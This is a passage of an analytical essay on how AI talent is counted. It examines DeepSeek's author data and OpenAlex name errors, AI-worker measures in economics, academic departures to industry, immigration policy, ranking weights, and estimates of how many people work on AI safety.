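As Johnston and Zegart acknowledge, DeepSeek's 2025 papers became famous, and everyone named on them gained citations. The rise in citations therefore does not mean that DeepSeek hired more experienced people.

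Johnston and Zegart also report that the "Key Team", the 31 people who signed every paper, stayed the same size when their update added the last two papers. This is hard to reconcile with the author lists, because only 31 people had signed all of the first five, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) does not list one of them, Luo Fuli, among its research and engineering staff. The update also gives the team's earlier median citation count as roughly 700, while the first study gave 501. Johnston and Zegart may have redefined the group, so the reported rise to 1,200 is not a reliable comparison.

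### Who returned from America

Of the 49 authors with American experience in the first study, 31 had a US affiliation for only one year, according to OpenAlex, and nine had one for five years or more. At least 32 of the 49 ended up in China. In the update, 70 percent of all authors with international experience ended up there.

Zegart and Johnston treat these figures as evidence that the United States fails to keep the people it trains. But they looked only at people who had worked for a Chinese company. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America, 900 stayed, and 30 of the 100 who went home joined DeepSeek, all of DeepSeek's American-trained staff would be people who had returned, even though America kept 90 percent of the group. Sheehan and Zhuang started from researchers who were in America in 2019, which is the right group for this question, and found that 87 of 100 were still there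 six years later.

### Researchers with the same name

The 2025 data place 15 authors at American institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, although everyone in the study had worked on a DeepSeek model and nearly all of them should therefore have ended up in China. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China. One of them, Erhang Li, supposedly works for Intel in Britain, but *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists Li among DeepSeek's current research and engineering staff.

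Zegart and Johnston name Peiyi Wang, Ruiqi Ge and Bingxuan Wang as examples of people who stayed in America after training there. All three were on DeepSeek's staff list in December 2025. Bingxuan Wang has since joined Tencent, according to 冯's *DeepSeek无人创业* ("Nobody leaves DeepSeek to found a company", 2026).

OpenAlex probably merged some of these people with others of the same name. Its software matches authors by name, publication record and citations, and Chinese names are especially hard to tell apart because many are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of one OpenAlex author record with 19,030 publications, which would take one person 52 years at a paper a day. The 65 American institutions in the DeepSeek data include at least ten hospitals, medical schools and drug companies, as well as ORCID,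 which issues identification numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. A few DeepSeek staff may have worked in medicine, but ties to this many medical organisations seem unlikely.

Merging two people's records can add a false foreign affiliation but cannot remove a real one, so it makes the share of authors who never left China look too low. If the 15 authors with current American affiliations had never left China, that share would have been 63 percent in 2025 instead of 55.

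Software can also split one person into two profiles, so a researcher whose American doctorate sits in the second profile would look entirely home-grown. The improved matching method for Chinese names in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) still misses roughly a fifth of true matches (a recall of about 0.81). *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for OpenAlex, where a manual check of 100 authors found 96 correct. But those authors had published at machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer authors at such conferences were Chinese.

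The errors visible in the DeepSeek data are mostly mergers, so more than half of the authors probably never worked or studied abroad. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further, describing the team as "entirely educated in China". The Hoover figures don't support that, although the true share educated only in China may be higher than they suggest.

### How many people it takes

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best models. DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees, and not all of them do research. Its V3 paper credited 197 people, of whom 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 only on business and compliance. The paper on R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, credited 194 people, 18 of them as core contributors. The V4 paper lists people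 alphabetically by first name, so the order doesn't show who contributed most.

Even all 356 authors, including those who have left, equal only about 3 percent of the number of NeurIPS authors working in China in 2025 and less than 0.1 percent of CSET's count of AI development workers in the United States. A count of China's AI developers would not change if all 356 had instead taken jobs building recommendation software for shopping sites.

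A larger talent pool probably contains more people who can do this kind of research, but a headcount can't show how many.

In June 2026 DeepSeek announced plans to double its workforce, and in September it advertised 150 engineering jobs, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. The jobs were in backend development and computing systems for AI agents, so they suggest a need for people to run its products more than a shortage of researchers.

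### How unequal research output is

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted how often each author's name appeared in an index of chemistry papers. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) describes the pattern he found, now called Lotka's law. In its general form, the number of authors with *n* papers is

*A*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵃ,

where *C* is the number with one paper and *a* sets how quickly the numbers fall. Lotka's value for *a* was about 2, so a quarter as many people write two papers as write one, and a ninth as many write three. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) fitted the formula to AI research and found a value of 2.84. The table applies both values to 1,000 imaginary authors who write at most 20 papers each, with no co-authors.

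| Papers per author | Authors, *a* = 2 | Their papers | Authors, *a* = 2.84 | Their papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 627 | 627 | 810 | 810 |
| 2 to 4 | 265 | 679 | 165 | 397 |
| 5 to 9 | 73 | 467 | 20 | 126 |
| 10 to 20 | 35 | 482 | 5 | 69 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,255 | 1,000 | 1,402 |

With Lotka's value, the 11 percent of authors who write five or more papers produce 42 percent of the total. With the AI value, only 2.5 percent of authors are that productive, and they produce 14 percent. The AI figures show that about four-fifths of the names in a count of AI authors belong to people who published once, not that a few prolific people write most of the papers.

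Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a paper that nobody reads. Citations are a rough way to tell them apart, and they are distributed far more unequally than papers. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model and found an average of 4,403 citations but a median of 338. The group therefore has about 1.17 million citations in total. The less-cited half have at most 338 each, or about 45,000 together, which is 4 percent of the total. The same calculation for DeepSeek gives at most 12 percent. Merged profiles may exaggerate the inequality in both groups, and people with long academic careers tend to have more citations, so these figures don't show who contributed most to either model.

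Zegart and Johnston argue from a comparison with OpenAI that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were more academically established than their American rivals. The Key Team's median of 501 was higher than OpenAI's 338, but this compares DeepSeek's most consistent contributors with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

### What Meta was willing to pay

In 2025 Meta acted as though a few researchers were worth far more than the rest. Its Llama 4 model had disappointed, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" lab. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) reports a deal worth $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. It also reports an offer of as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up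 Thinking Machines Lab. Meta called reports of that offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", but Tulloch later joined the company.

The median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000 a year, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). Deitke's deal averages $62.5 million a year, or 156 times as much. In October 2025, while trying to improve its research, Meta also cut about 600 jobs from its AI research and infrastructure units (The Next Web, 2026).

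These offers are evidence of what Meta believed, not that Deitke does the work of 156 people. Much of the pay was in stock, whose value could fall. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the premium was for "a small number of leadership roles", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Hiring a star may also weaken a rival or attract other recruits. A company with a large computing budget can also afford to pay heavily for small improvements. If a researcher makes $10 billion of computing one percent more efficient, that saves $100 million, even if the next-best candidate would have found nearly as much.

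Pay in China is also a poor measure of productivity. Top AI specialists there earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is less than a twentieth of Deitke's average, but they are surely more than a twentieth as productive.

Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro on most benchmarks. They attribute this partly to the disruption of rebuilding a whole team, and thought in July that Meta could catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year at the earliest. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) calls Muse Spark the company's most credible model yet. The hiring may have helped, but Meta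 changed its leadership, data and computing power at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the star researchers.

### One company that succeeded

Zegart and Johnston studied DeepSeek because it had succeeded. If ten companies each hired 200 equally good researchers and only one built a leading model, a study of that company alone would suggest that 200 such people are enough, even though companies with such staff succeeded only one time in ten. Some Chinese companies have dropped out of building their own models. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews says that fewer teams now train general-purpose models from scratch, and that only about a dozen companies in the country can sustain the cost. Comparing DeepSeek's staff with the staff of the companies that gave up would show much more about the value of its researchers than another study of DeepSeek alone.

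DeepSeek's researchers also needed computing power. The company's widely repeated figure of $6 million for training V3 covered only the final run, and Zegart and Johnston cite estimates of total computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. Kan and colleagues argue that Chinese developers have too little computing power to reach the frontier. If they are right, a shortage of computing power rather than talent explains at least part of DeepSeek's eight-month lag.

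Management may matter too. 冯 describes a research team with only two levels, the founder Liang Wenfeng and everyone else, where young researchers can quickly get computing power to try a good idea. Liang discourages overtime because he thinks tired people make bad decisions and waste computing power.

Four of the original 31 Key Team members took jobs at other Chinese companies between November 2025 and April 2026. DeepSeek still released V4 that April, but the V4 paper credits three of the four, so the release doesn't prove that the company could do without them. Liang told investors that keeping the team together was a core interest he would not compromise on.

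## What employers, universities and governments have used the counts for

Economists count a company's AI staff to estimate how much it invests in AI. Studies of universities count the researchers who leave for industry, and governments cite national totals when they argue about immigration. Researchers have tested the company counts against later results more thoroughly than the other two, but mostly against sales and jobs rather than research.

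### AI staff as a measure of company investment

Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues counted the companies' AI workers instead. They used 535 million career profiles from the data firm Cognism and 180 million US job postings from Burning Glass (now Lightcast). The profiles covered about 64 percent of the American workforce in 2018.

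They did not choose the AI skills by hand. For each of about 15,000 skills they calculated

*w* = (postings that ask for the skill and mention a core AI field) / (all postings that ask for the skill),

where the core fields are AI itself, machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. TensorFlow scores 0.9 and Microsoft Office 0.003. The score for a posting is the average for all the skills it lists, and anything above 0.1 counts as an AI job. A posting that asks for TensorFlow, data modelling (0.04) and quantitative analysis (0.03) scores 0.32 and qualifies easily. If the employer adds seven routine office skills that score almost nothing, the average drops to just under 0.1 and the same job no longer counts.

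The main measure counted a person as an AI worker in a given year if one of the 67 terms most closely tied to AI appeared in their profile, whether in a job title, job description, patent, publication or award. Measures based on profiles and on postings gave similar results for growth, but often ranked companies differently by their share of AI workers. The rank correlation between the two measures in 2018 was 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

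Babina and colleagues then compared 1,052 listed American companies outside the technology sector between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in a company's share of AI workers was associated with additional growth of 19.5 percent in sales (about 2 percent a year), 18.1 percent in employment and 22.3 percent in market value. Among the smallest third of companies, the relationship disappeared once they allowed for other differences between companies.

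AI workers made up only 0.29 percent of staff at listed companies in 2018, and the typical company had not increased its share since 2010. The share rose by 0.35 percentage points at the 90th percentile, or 35 people in a company of 10,000. Such small numbers of people probably did not produce the extra growth by themselves, and Babina and colleagues warn against concluding that they did. A company that hired AI workers and changed nothing else should not expect an extra 2 percent growth a year, because new products need other investment too. The count seems to indicate that wider investment.

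### Whether the hiring caused the growth

The timing suggests that growth did not cause the AI hiring, even though fast-growing companies can afford more AI specialists. Companies that hired AI workers had not been growing faster than others beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two or three years later. AI hiring between 2010 and 2015 also predicted growth between 2015 and 2020, which is the closest the study comes to a forecast. The results changed little after accounting for investment in robots, other information technology and ordinary data analysis.

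Babina and colleagues also looked for a reason to hire AI workers that had nothing to do with a company's prospects. Some universities were strong in AI research before 2010, when few companies outside the technology sector wanted it. A company that already recruited its engineers from those universities could hire AI graduates more easily once the boom began. They measured this advantage as

exposure = Σ (share of the company's 2010 technical staff from university *u*) × (1 if *u* was strong in AI, otherwise 0).

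A company that drew 30 percent of its technical staff from such universities has an exposure of 0.3. The economists then used only the part of each company's AI hiring that exposure predicted. With all their controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI hiring raised sales by 32 percent, employment by 33 percent and market value by 36 percent. With fewer controls, the estimate for sales was as high as 51 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

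This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if old ties to those universities affected growth solely through AI hiring. Babina and colleagues controlled for each company's ties to universities that were strong in computer science or ranked in the top ten, and found that companies with high exposure had not grown faster before 2010. But graduates of strong AI departments may also have brought useful contacts or knowledge of other new software. No set of controls can rule this out, though the case for some causal effect is good.

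### Growth without productivity, until recently

The extra growth came from new products. A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks and 23 percent more product patents. Costs and employment rose roughly in line with sales, so the companies became larger but no more productive.

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds that AI staffing is now associated with productivity growth, although it was not over the previous decade. Between 2018 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation difference in AI staffing was associated with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker, or about one point a year, according to *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026). Babina, He and Jiang trace the gain to firm-specific knowledge that a company can reuse, such as a system that records how its experts make decisions. They classify 58 percent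 of AI jobs as building such knowledge, compared with 31 percent of other jobs.

The delay fits evidence from McElheran et al. (2025) of a "J-curve", in which productivity falls at first when companies adopt AI and improves later. But the technology also changed, and the 2026 measure includes people who work with generative AI and AI agents, which hardly existed commercially in 2018. The gains may come from the delayed effects of earlier investments, from better tools, or from both.

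Economists who measure AI differently don't always agree about how it helps. Morse and Nain look at innovations that draw on AI rather than staff, and find that growth comes from better processes as well as new products. Babina reviews the available data in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026) and warns that measures of invention, use, in-house skill and outsourcing capture different things and can lead to different conclusions. Counting staff misses companies that buy AI from suppliers. This mattered little in 2018, since adding workers who mentioned outside AI software left the results unchanged. It probably matters more now that any company can rent a leading model. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) adds that a company's exposure to AI depends partly on which other companies it exchanges staff with,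 because people carry knowledge between employers.

None of this shows that AI staffing predicts research output. Babina and colleagues excluded technology companies from their main analysis because they wanted to study the use of AI rather than its invention. Companies that added AI workers tended to spend more on R&D, but the correlation was only 0.27.

### Researchers who move to industry

Publications are a poor way to track academics who move into companies, because people who leave universities publish less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked people who had published AI papers to their US Census Bureau employment records, and so could follow 42,000 researchers from 2001 to 2021 whether or not they kept publishing.

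Industry employed 48 percent of these researchers in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. Over roughly the same period, its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent. Dividing each sector's share of papers by its share of researchers gives a rough measure of papers per head. The average academic produced about 2.5 times as many papers as the average industry researcher in 2001, and about 4.5 times as many in 2019. Estimating industry's share of researchers from its share of papers in 2019 would therefore have given less than half the actual figure.

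Akcigit and colleagues compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age and field who moved from one university to another. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were writing 64 percent fewer papers than the comparison group and obtaining more than six times as many patents. They earned 63 percent more. At the 99th percentile, pay in industry reached $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 in academia, both in 2015 dollars.

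The 68 percent figure describes where people who have published AI research now work, and some of them have stopped doing research. In these data, a person counts as an AI researcher from their first paper onward, if most of their work is in AI. Someone who published once as a doctoral student and now writes payment software for a bank still counts. "Industry" also means everything outside universities, colleges and business schools, including hospitals.

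The departure rate has a similar problem. The share of academic AI researchers who leave each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent during the 2010s and early 2020s, and among those under 40 from 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. But universities employ many doctoral students as teaching or research assistants, so a student who graduates and joins Google counts as leaving academia. That is a different loss from a professor's resignation, and universities have long trained people for industry.

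Akcigit and colleagues also report that young researchers increasingly went to "incumbents", companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent after 2017, and they link the rise to the publication that year of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have reached the age threshold around 2018. Part of the increase may therefore come from Google's recruits being reclassified, although moves to younger and smaller companies did not fall correspondingly.

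### What happened to the students

Professors also train students. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) asked whether professors' departures from universities affected start-ups. They found 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. They then looked at 504 AI start-up founders who had graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

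When departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher, the university produced nearly 5 percent fewer AI founders among students graduating four to six years later. Those founders' companies also raised 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million less. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, nor did departures of untenured staff. Gofman and Jin think the departures most hurt students who arrived after the professor had left and so learned nothing from them.

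Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If a university or its city were in general decline, its graduates should also have founded fewer companies in other areas of information technology, but those start-ups were not affected. The universities attracted as many winners of prestigious AI doctoral fellowships as before. Local conditions are also unlikely to be the cause, because 87 percent of the founders set up in another city.

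The estimate has shrunk as the data have grown. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises an earlier version with 363 founders instead of 504, in which the same increase in departures reduced the number of founders by 13 percent. The average university in the study produced about two AI founders every three years, so the later estimate of a 5 percent reduction means one fewer founder per university in about 30 years. Gofman and Jin did not measure the loss to research, which could be larger or smaller.

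*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) did look at research, using OpenAlex, the catalogue behind the DeepSeek study. It found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their work afterwards tended to be less novel and have less impact. Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway, because companies recruit people who have just had a great success, and few researchers repeat one every year. Employers may also keep the best later work secret. The finding is therefore better evidence that public science loses something than that the researchers become less productive.

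The movement of AI researchers into industry had not reversed by 2021, when the best data ended. ChatGPT later set off a new round of hiring. According to MIT Sloan, about 70 percent of people with AI doctorates take jobs in industry, up from 20 percent two decades earlier. Recruitment has since spread beyond computer science. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reported in July 2026 that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek had joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas had joined Google, all while on leave from their universities. A count that gives each person one employer must put these economists in either academia or industry, though they may return to their universities or work for both. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics were more likely to hold a second job after 2017 than before, and their records miss most consulting work.

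### The same kind of number for opposite policies

Official texts show which figures a government cited, but not whether it would have acted differently without them. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, used talent figures to argue for action in its final report of March 2021. It warned that the number of US-born students in AI doctoral programmes had not grown since 1990 and that other countries were competing harder for foreign students. It recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to every graduate with a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) from an accredited American university.

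Congress did neither, although the commission's figures were clearly part of the debate. The House of Representatives passed an exemption from the green card limits for people with STEM doctorates in February 2022, but the CHIPS and Science Act enacted that August did not include it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told officials to make it easier for AI specialists to get visas, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

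The commission's warning has proved half right. The American share of NeurIPS authors has fallen sharply since 2019, as the commission would have expected. But the number of authors in the United States has risen, and American companies still make the strongest models.

President Trump cited headcounts to justify restricting skilled immigration in September 2025, when he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions, the main route for skilled foreign workers. His proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, put the number of foreign STEM workers at 1.2 million in 2000 and almost 2.5 million in 2019, while total STEM employment grew by only 44.5 percent. The commission had treated more foreign specialists as more national capacity, whereas Trump argued that they meant fewer jobs and lower pay for Americans. Neither conclusion follows from the number of workers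 alone, because both depend on whether the newcomers replace American workers or create work for them, which may differ between a routine programming job and a research post.

The proclamation's figures cover all of STEM, so they are weak evidence about AI researchers. Officials said in October 2025 that the payment did not apply to people changing immigration status from within the country, such as students taking a first job. Many foreign AI researchers arrive as students, which should reduce the payment's effect on them.

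Premier Li Qiang had signed the decree creating China's K visa by August 2025, before Trump's proclamation. The visa came into force on 1 October, less than two weeks after the proclamation, and many commentators presented it as a reply. The decree adds a visa for young foreign scientists and technologists to an existing list. It cites no talent figures, although counts showing how few foreign researchers work in China would have been a good reason to create the visa.

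Britain's High Potential Individual visa admits recent graduates of leading foreign universities, which the government chose from general world rankings. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's adviser, pointed out that this excluded graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and the Indian Institutes of Technology, which train some of the world's best AI researchers. In November 2025 the government extended the list from the top 50 universities to the top 100 and capped applicants at 8,000 a year.

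Clifford's plan set a training target before there was a count that might have justified it. It called for Britain to prepare to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, and also asked officials to find out how large the skills gap was.

### How rankings turn counts into places

National AI rankings combine many indicators into one score. The compiler usually puts each indicator on a common scale, say from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

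score = Σ (weight × scaled indicator).

The choice of talent indicator can affect a country's ranking as much as the weight given to it. In the 2023 *Global AI Index*, by the British news company Tortoise Media, China came second overall but only 20th for talent, while India came second for talent and 14th overall. Tortoise relied heavily on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, where Chinese specialists are under-represented. A count of 2022 NeurIPS authors would have put China second for talent.

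Figures from the 2026 Stanford AI Index show how the weight given to each indicator can affect a country's rank. Three possible indicators are the number of AI authors and inventors, that number per head, and relative AI skill penetration. The United States has 64.8 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, Germany about 58 and India about 3.5. The table ranks only these three countries and scales each indicator from 0 to 100.

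| Weights: number of people, number per head, AI skills | United States | India | Germany | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72 | 34 | 30 | United States, India, Germany |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 79 | 25 | 44 | United States, Germany, India |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 50 | 60 | 18 | India, United States, Germany |

Each set of weights is defensible for some purpose, but none is a neutral measure of research capacity. A company choosing where to open a large office might care most about AI skills, while a small country comparing itself with its neighbours would look at numbers per head. Stanford's ranking tool lets users set the weights themselves, which at least makes the choice visible.

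### Whether counting rewards quantity

Critics object that all these measures reward quantity. A country can climb a ranking by training thousands of people to an ordinary standard, even if a few exceptional researchers would add more to its research.

People who use the counts can reasonably reply that it is possible to count only people above a certain standard, as MacroPolo did, or that a count can track total investment in AI even if it ignores quality. The results of Babina and colleagues support the second reply for companies between 2010 and 2018. It is weaker for governments. A company pays for every AI worker it hires, so it has a reason to stop hiring when they are no longer useful, but a ministry that has promised to train tens of thousands of people can meet its target whether or not anyone needs them.

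The British government has also tried the opposite approach. Its £54 million Global Talent Fund, announced in June 2025, aims to bring only 60 to 80 researchers to the country, across several fields. Even if all 80 worked on AI, they would barely change a count of everyone with AI skills, but they would add about a tenth to the number of British NeurIPS authors, which was roughly 780 in 2025 if the Carnegie Endowment's sample is representative.

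## Counting AI safety researchers and comparing them with the rest of the field

Even 60 to 80 more people would be a large addition to AI safety research. Stephen McAleese has published what are probably the most detailed public counts of the field. He put technical safety research, which is work on AI systems themselves, at about 620 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 490 or so FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100 in 2022.

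Writers often compare figures like these with the size of the whole AI field to show how few people work on safety. The ratio of the rest of the field to safety researchers can be below 10 to 1 or above 800 to 1, depending on who is included in each group.

### From a list of organisations to a growth rate

McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety, estimated how many people at each work on it full-time, and added up the estimates. His 2025 list of technical organisations has 70 entries, 68 of them active. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 full-time equivalents. Many entries are university groups of three to ten people, and two are individual researchers.

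He found the organisations with web searches and Google's Gemini Deep Research tool, then visited their websites. He drew on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work for each estimate, but called the final number an intuitive guess. For large companies, he judged from their research agendas how many people worked full-time on safety or interpretability.

McAleese calculated the total number of FTEs for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve. The curve rises by 21 percent a year, doubling about every three and a half years. The number of organisations grew by 24 percent a year.

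The estimate of 21 percent annual growth is probably too low. McAleese had no staff numbers for earlier years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. His model therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. For 2015, the model gave a total of about 50, but a reader who knew the field then thought that at most 30 people in the world did this kind of work. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His 2022 model had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, and it gave a growth rate of 28 percent a year.

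Growth appears faster from the two totals than from the curve. An increase from 300 to 620 in three years is 27 percent a year. The 2022 total apparently also included about 80 independent and academic researchers in a row called "Other" that is missing from the 2025 list. Without them, the increase is from about 220 to 620, or 41 percent a year. But McAleese searched more thoroughly in 2025 and added organisations he had missed before, so some of this growth is not real.

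The same problem makes it hard to judge his earlier forecast. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, 22 percent below the 620 he found. The field may have grown faster than predicted, or the model's starting number may have been too low.

Another reader noticed that McAleese had also raised his estimates for past years, including 2016, which went from under 50 to over 100. The reader suggested that if each new count adds people who had already been in the field for years, the true current number may be 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his assumption about their past size. The added organisations suggest that others are still missing, but the new assumption would have raised the early figures even if the list had been complete.

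Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, also appears in the list twice by mistake, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese confirmed the error when a reader pointed it out, and another version of his count gives 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations. The difference is small compared with the number of people the list may leave out.

### Safety researchers outside safety organisations

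A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety without using that label, and so do several Chinese institutes that he had missed. The researcher also thought the center had about 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 on McAleese's list. Someone else put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 on the list.

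McAleese largely accepted this. He described the total as a proxy for the size of the field and said it misses people such as a language model researcher who spends part of the week testing models on ordinary benchmarks and the rest developing alignment methods. If 5,000 researchers each gave a tenth of their time to safety, they would contribute 500 FTEs, almost as much as everyone on the list.

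Some entries are probably too high. MATS, an AI safety training programme, has 20 FTEs on the technical list and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has 18, but some of their staff organise research rather than do it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has 25 on the non-technical list, but one of its staff estimated that only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese said he had tried to count only the relevant share of each organisation but might have overestimated some.

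The list probably omits far more people than it wrongly includes, judging by published papers. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and mid-2026 as AI safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had one, or 16 percent. The search missed some links, perhaps a tenth, but that hardly changes the result. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from people outside the organisations that McAleese set out to count.

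These papers also give a rough idea of how many people work on AI safety. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. NeurIPS had about 4.4 authors for every accepted paper in 2025, and at that rate about 4,400 people wrote at least one of the 999. Most of them probably worked on other subjects as well. If they spent a quarter of their time on safety, they would amount to about 1,100 FTEs, not counting safety researchers who published elsewhere or not at all.

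The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, mentions the combined 2025 total of 1,100 but thinks it may be an undercount for the same reason. It estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. This estimate covers risks such as misuse and concentration of power as well as technical alignment, so it cannot directly replace the 620. The organisation's earlier estimates were much lower. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised its figure from 300 FTEs to 400.

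Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment alone. He bases this on knowing the organisations, and says newer estimates commissioned by 80,000 Hours had not been published. The higher estimate is somewhat more believable because 80,000 Hours wants more people to enter the field, and a lower number would have suited that argument better.

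McAleese does not seem to have published a new count for 2026. At 21 percent growth, his list would have reached about 750 technical FTEs by September of that year. In the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he wrote that safety research at universities had probably grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher than his model's estimate.

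### More trainees than jobs on the list

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to an estimate from that spring. These programmes typically give participants a few months of supervised research, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a field of 620. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80 percent of people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10 percent founded safety organisations. If the other programmes did as well, they would supply 1,600 to 2,000 new safety researchers in one year, about three times the number on McAleese's list.

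Part of the explanation must be that many fellows do not go straight into full-time safety jobs. MATS is unusually prestigious, while some other programmes are short or remote. One person can also attend several programmes. Many graduates may also go to universities and companies that McAleese's list leaves out. Tracking everyone who completed a fellowship in one year would show how much each explanation matters, but most programmes have published little about what their alumni did next.

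### Where they work

McAleese's list has no column for location. Grouping its larger organisations by their main address gives a rough picture.

| Place | Organisations and technical FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Constellation 18, FAR 15, OpenAI 15, Transluce 15 | 203 |
| London | AI Security Institute 50, Google DeepMind 30, Apollo Research 19, Conjecture 10, London Initiative for AI Safety 10 | 119 |
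| Beijing | Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University 10 | 10 |

The organisations in the Bay Area and London rows account for just over half of the 620. With the smaller groups included, US-based organisations account for roughly 60 percent of the total. An organisation's main address is only a guide to where its people work, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MATS all have people in both the Bay Area and London.

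The non-technical list is more international than the technical one. Its largest entry is the European Commission's AI Office, with 50 FTEs, and four Chinese organisations together have 35, or 7 percent of the total. The only Chinese entry on the technical list, the Peking University group, makes up less than 2 percent of that list's total.

China's role looks much larger when papers are counted. *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024.

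| Country of at least one author's organisation | Safety articles | Share of all safety articles | Share of the most cited tenth | Growth, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

China was closer to the United States by the end of the period than the totals for the whole period suggest. If output in each country grew at a steady rate, the United States produced about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100. Tsinghua University had the most articles among the most cited tenth, with 145, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University with 126. Neither Tsinghua nor the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ranks third for all safety articles, is on McAleese's list.

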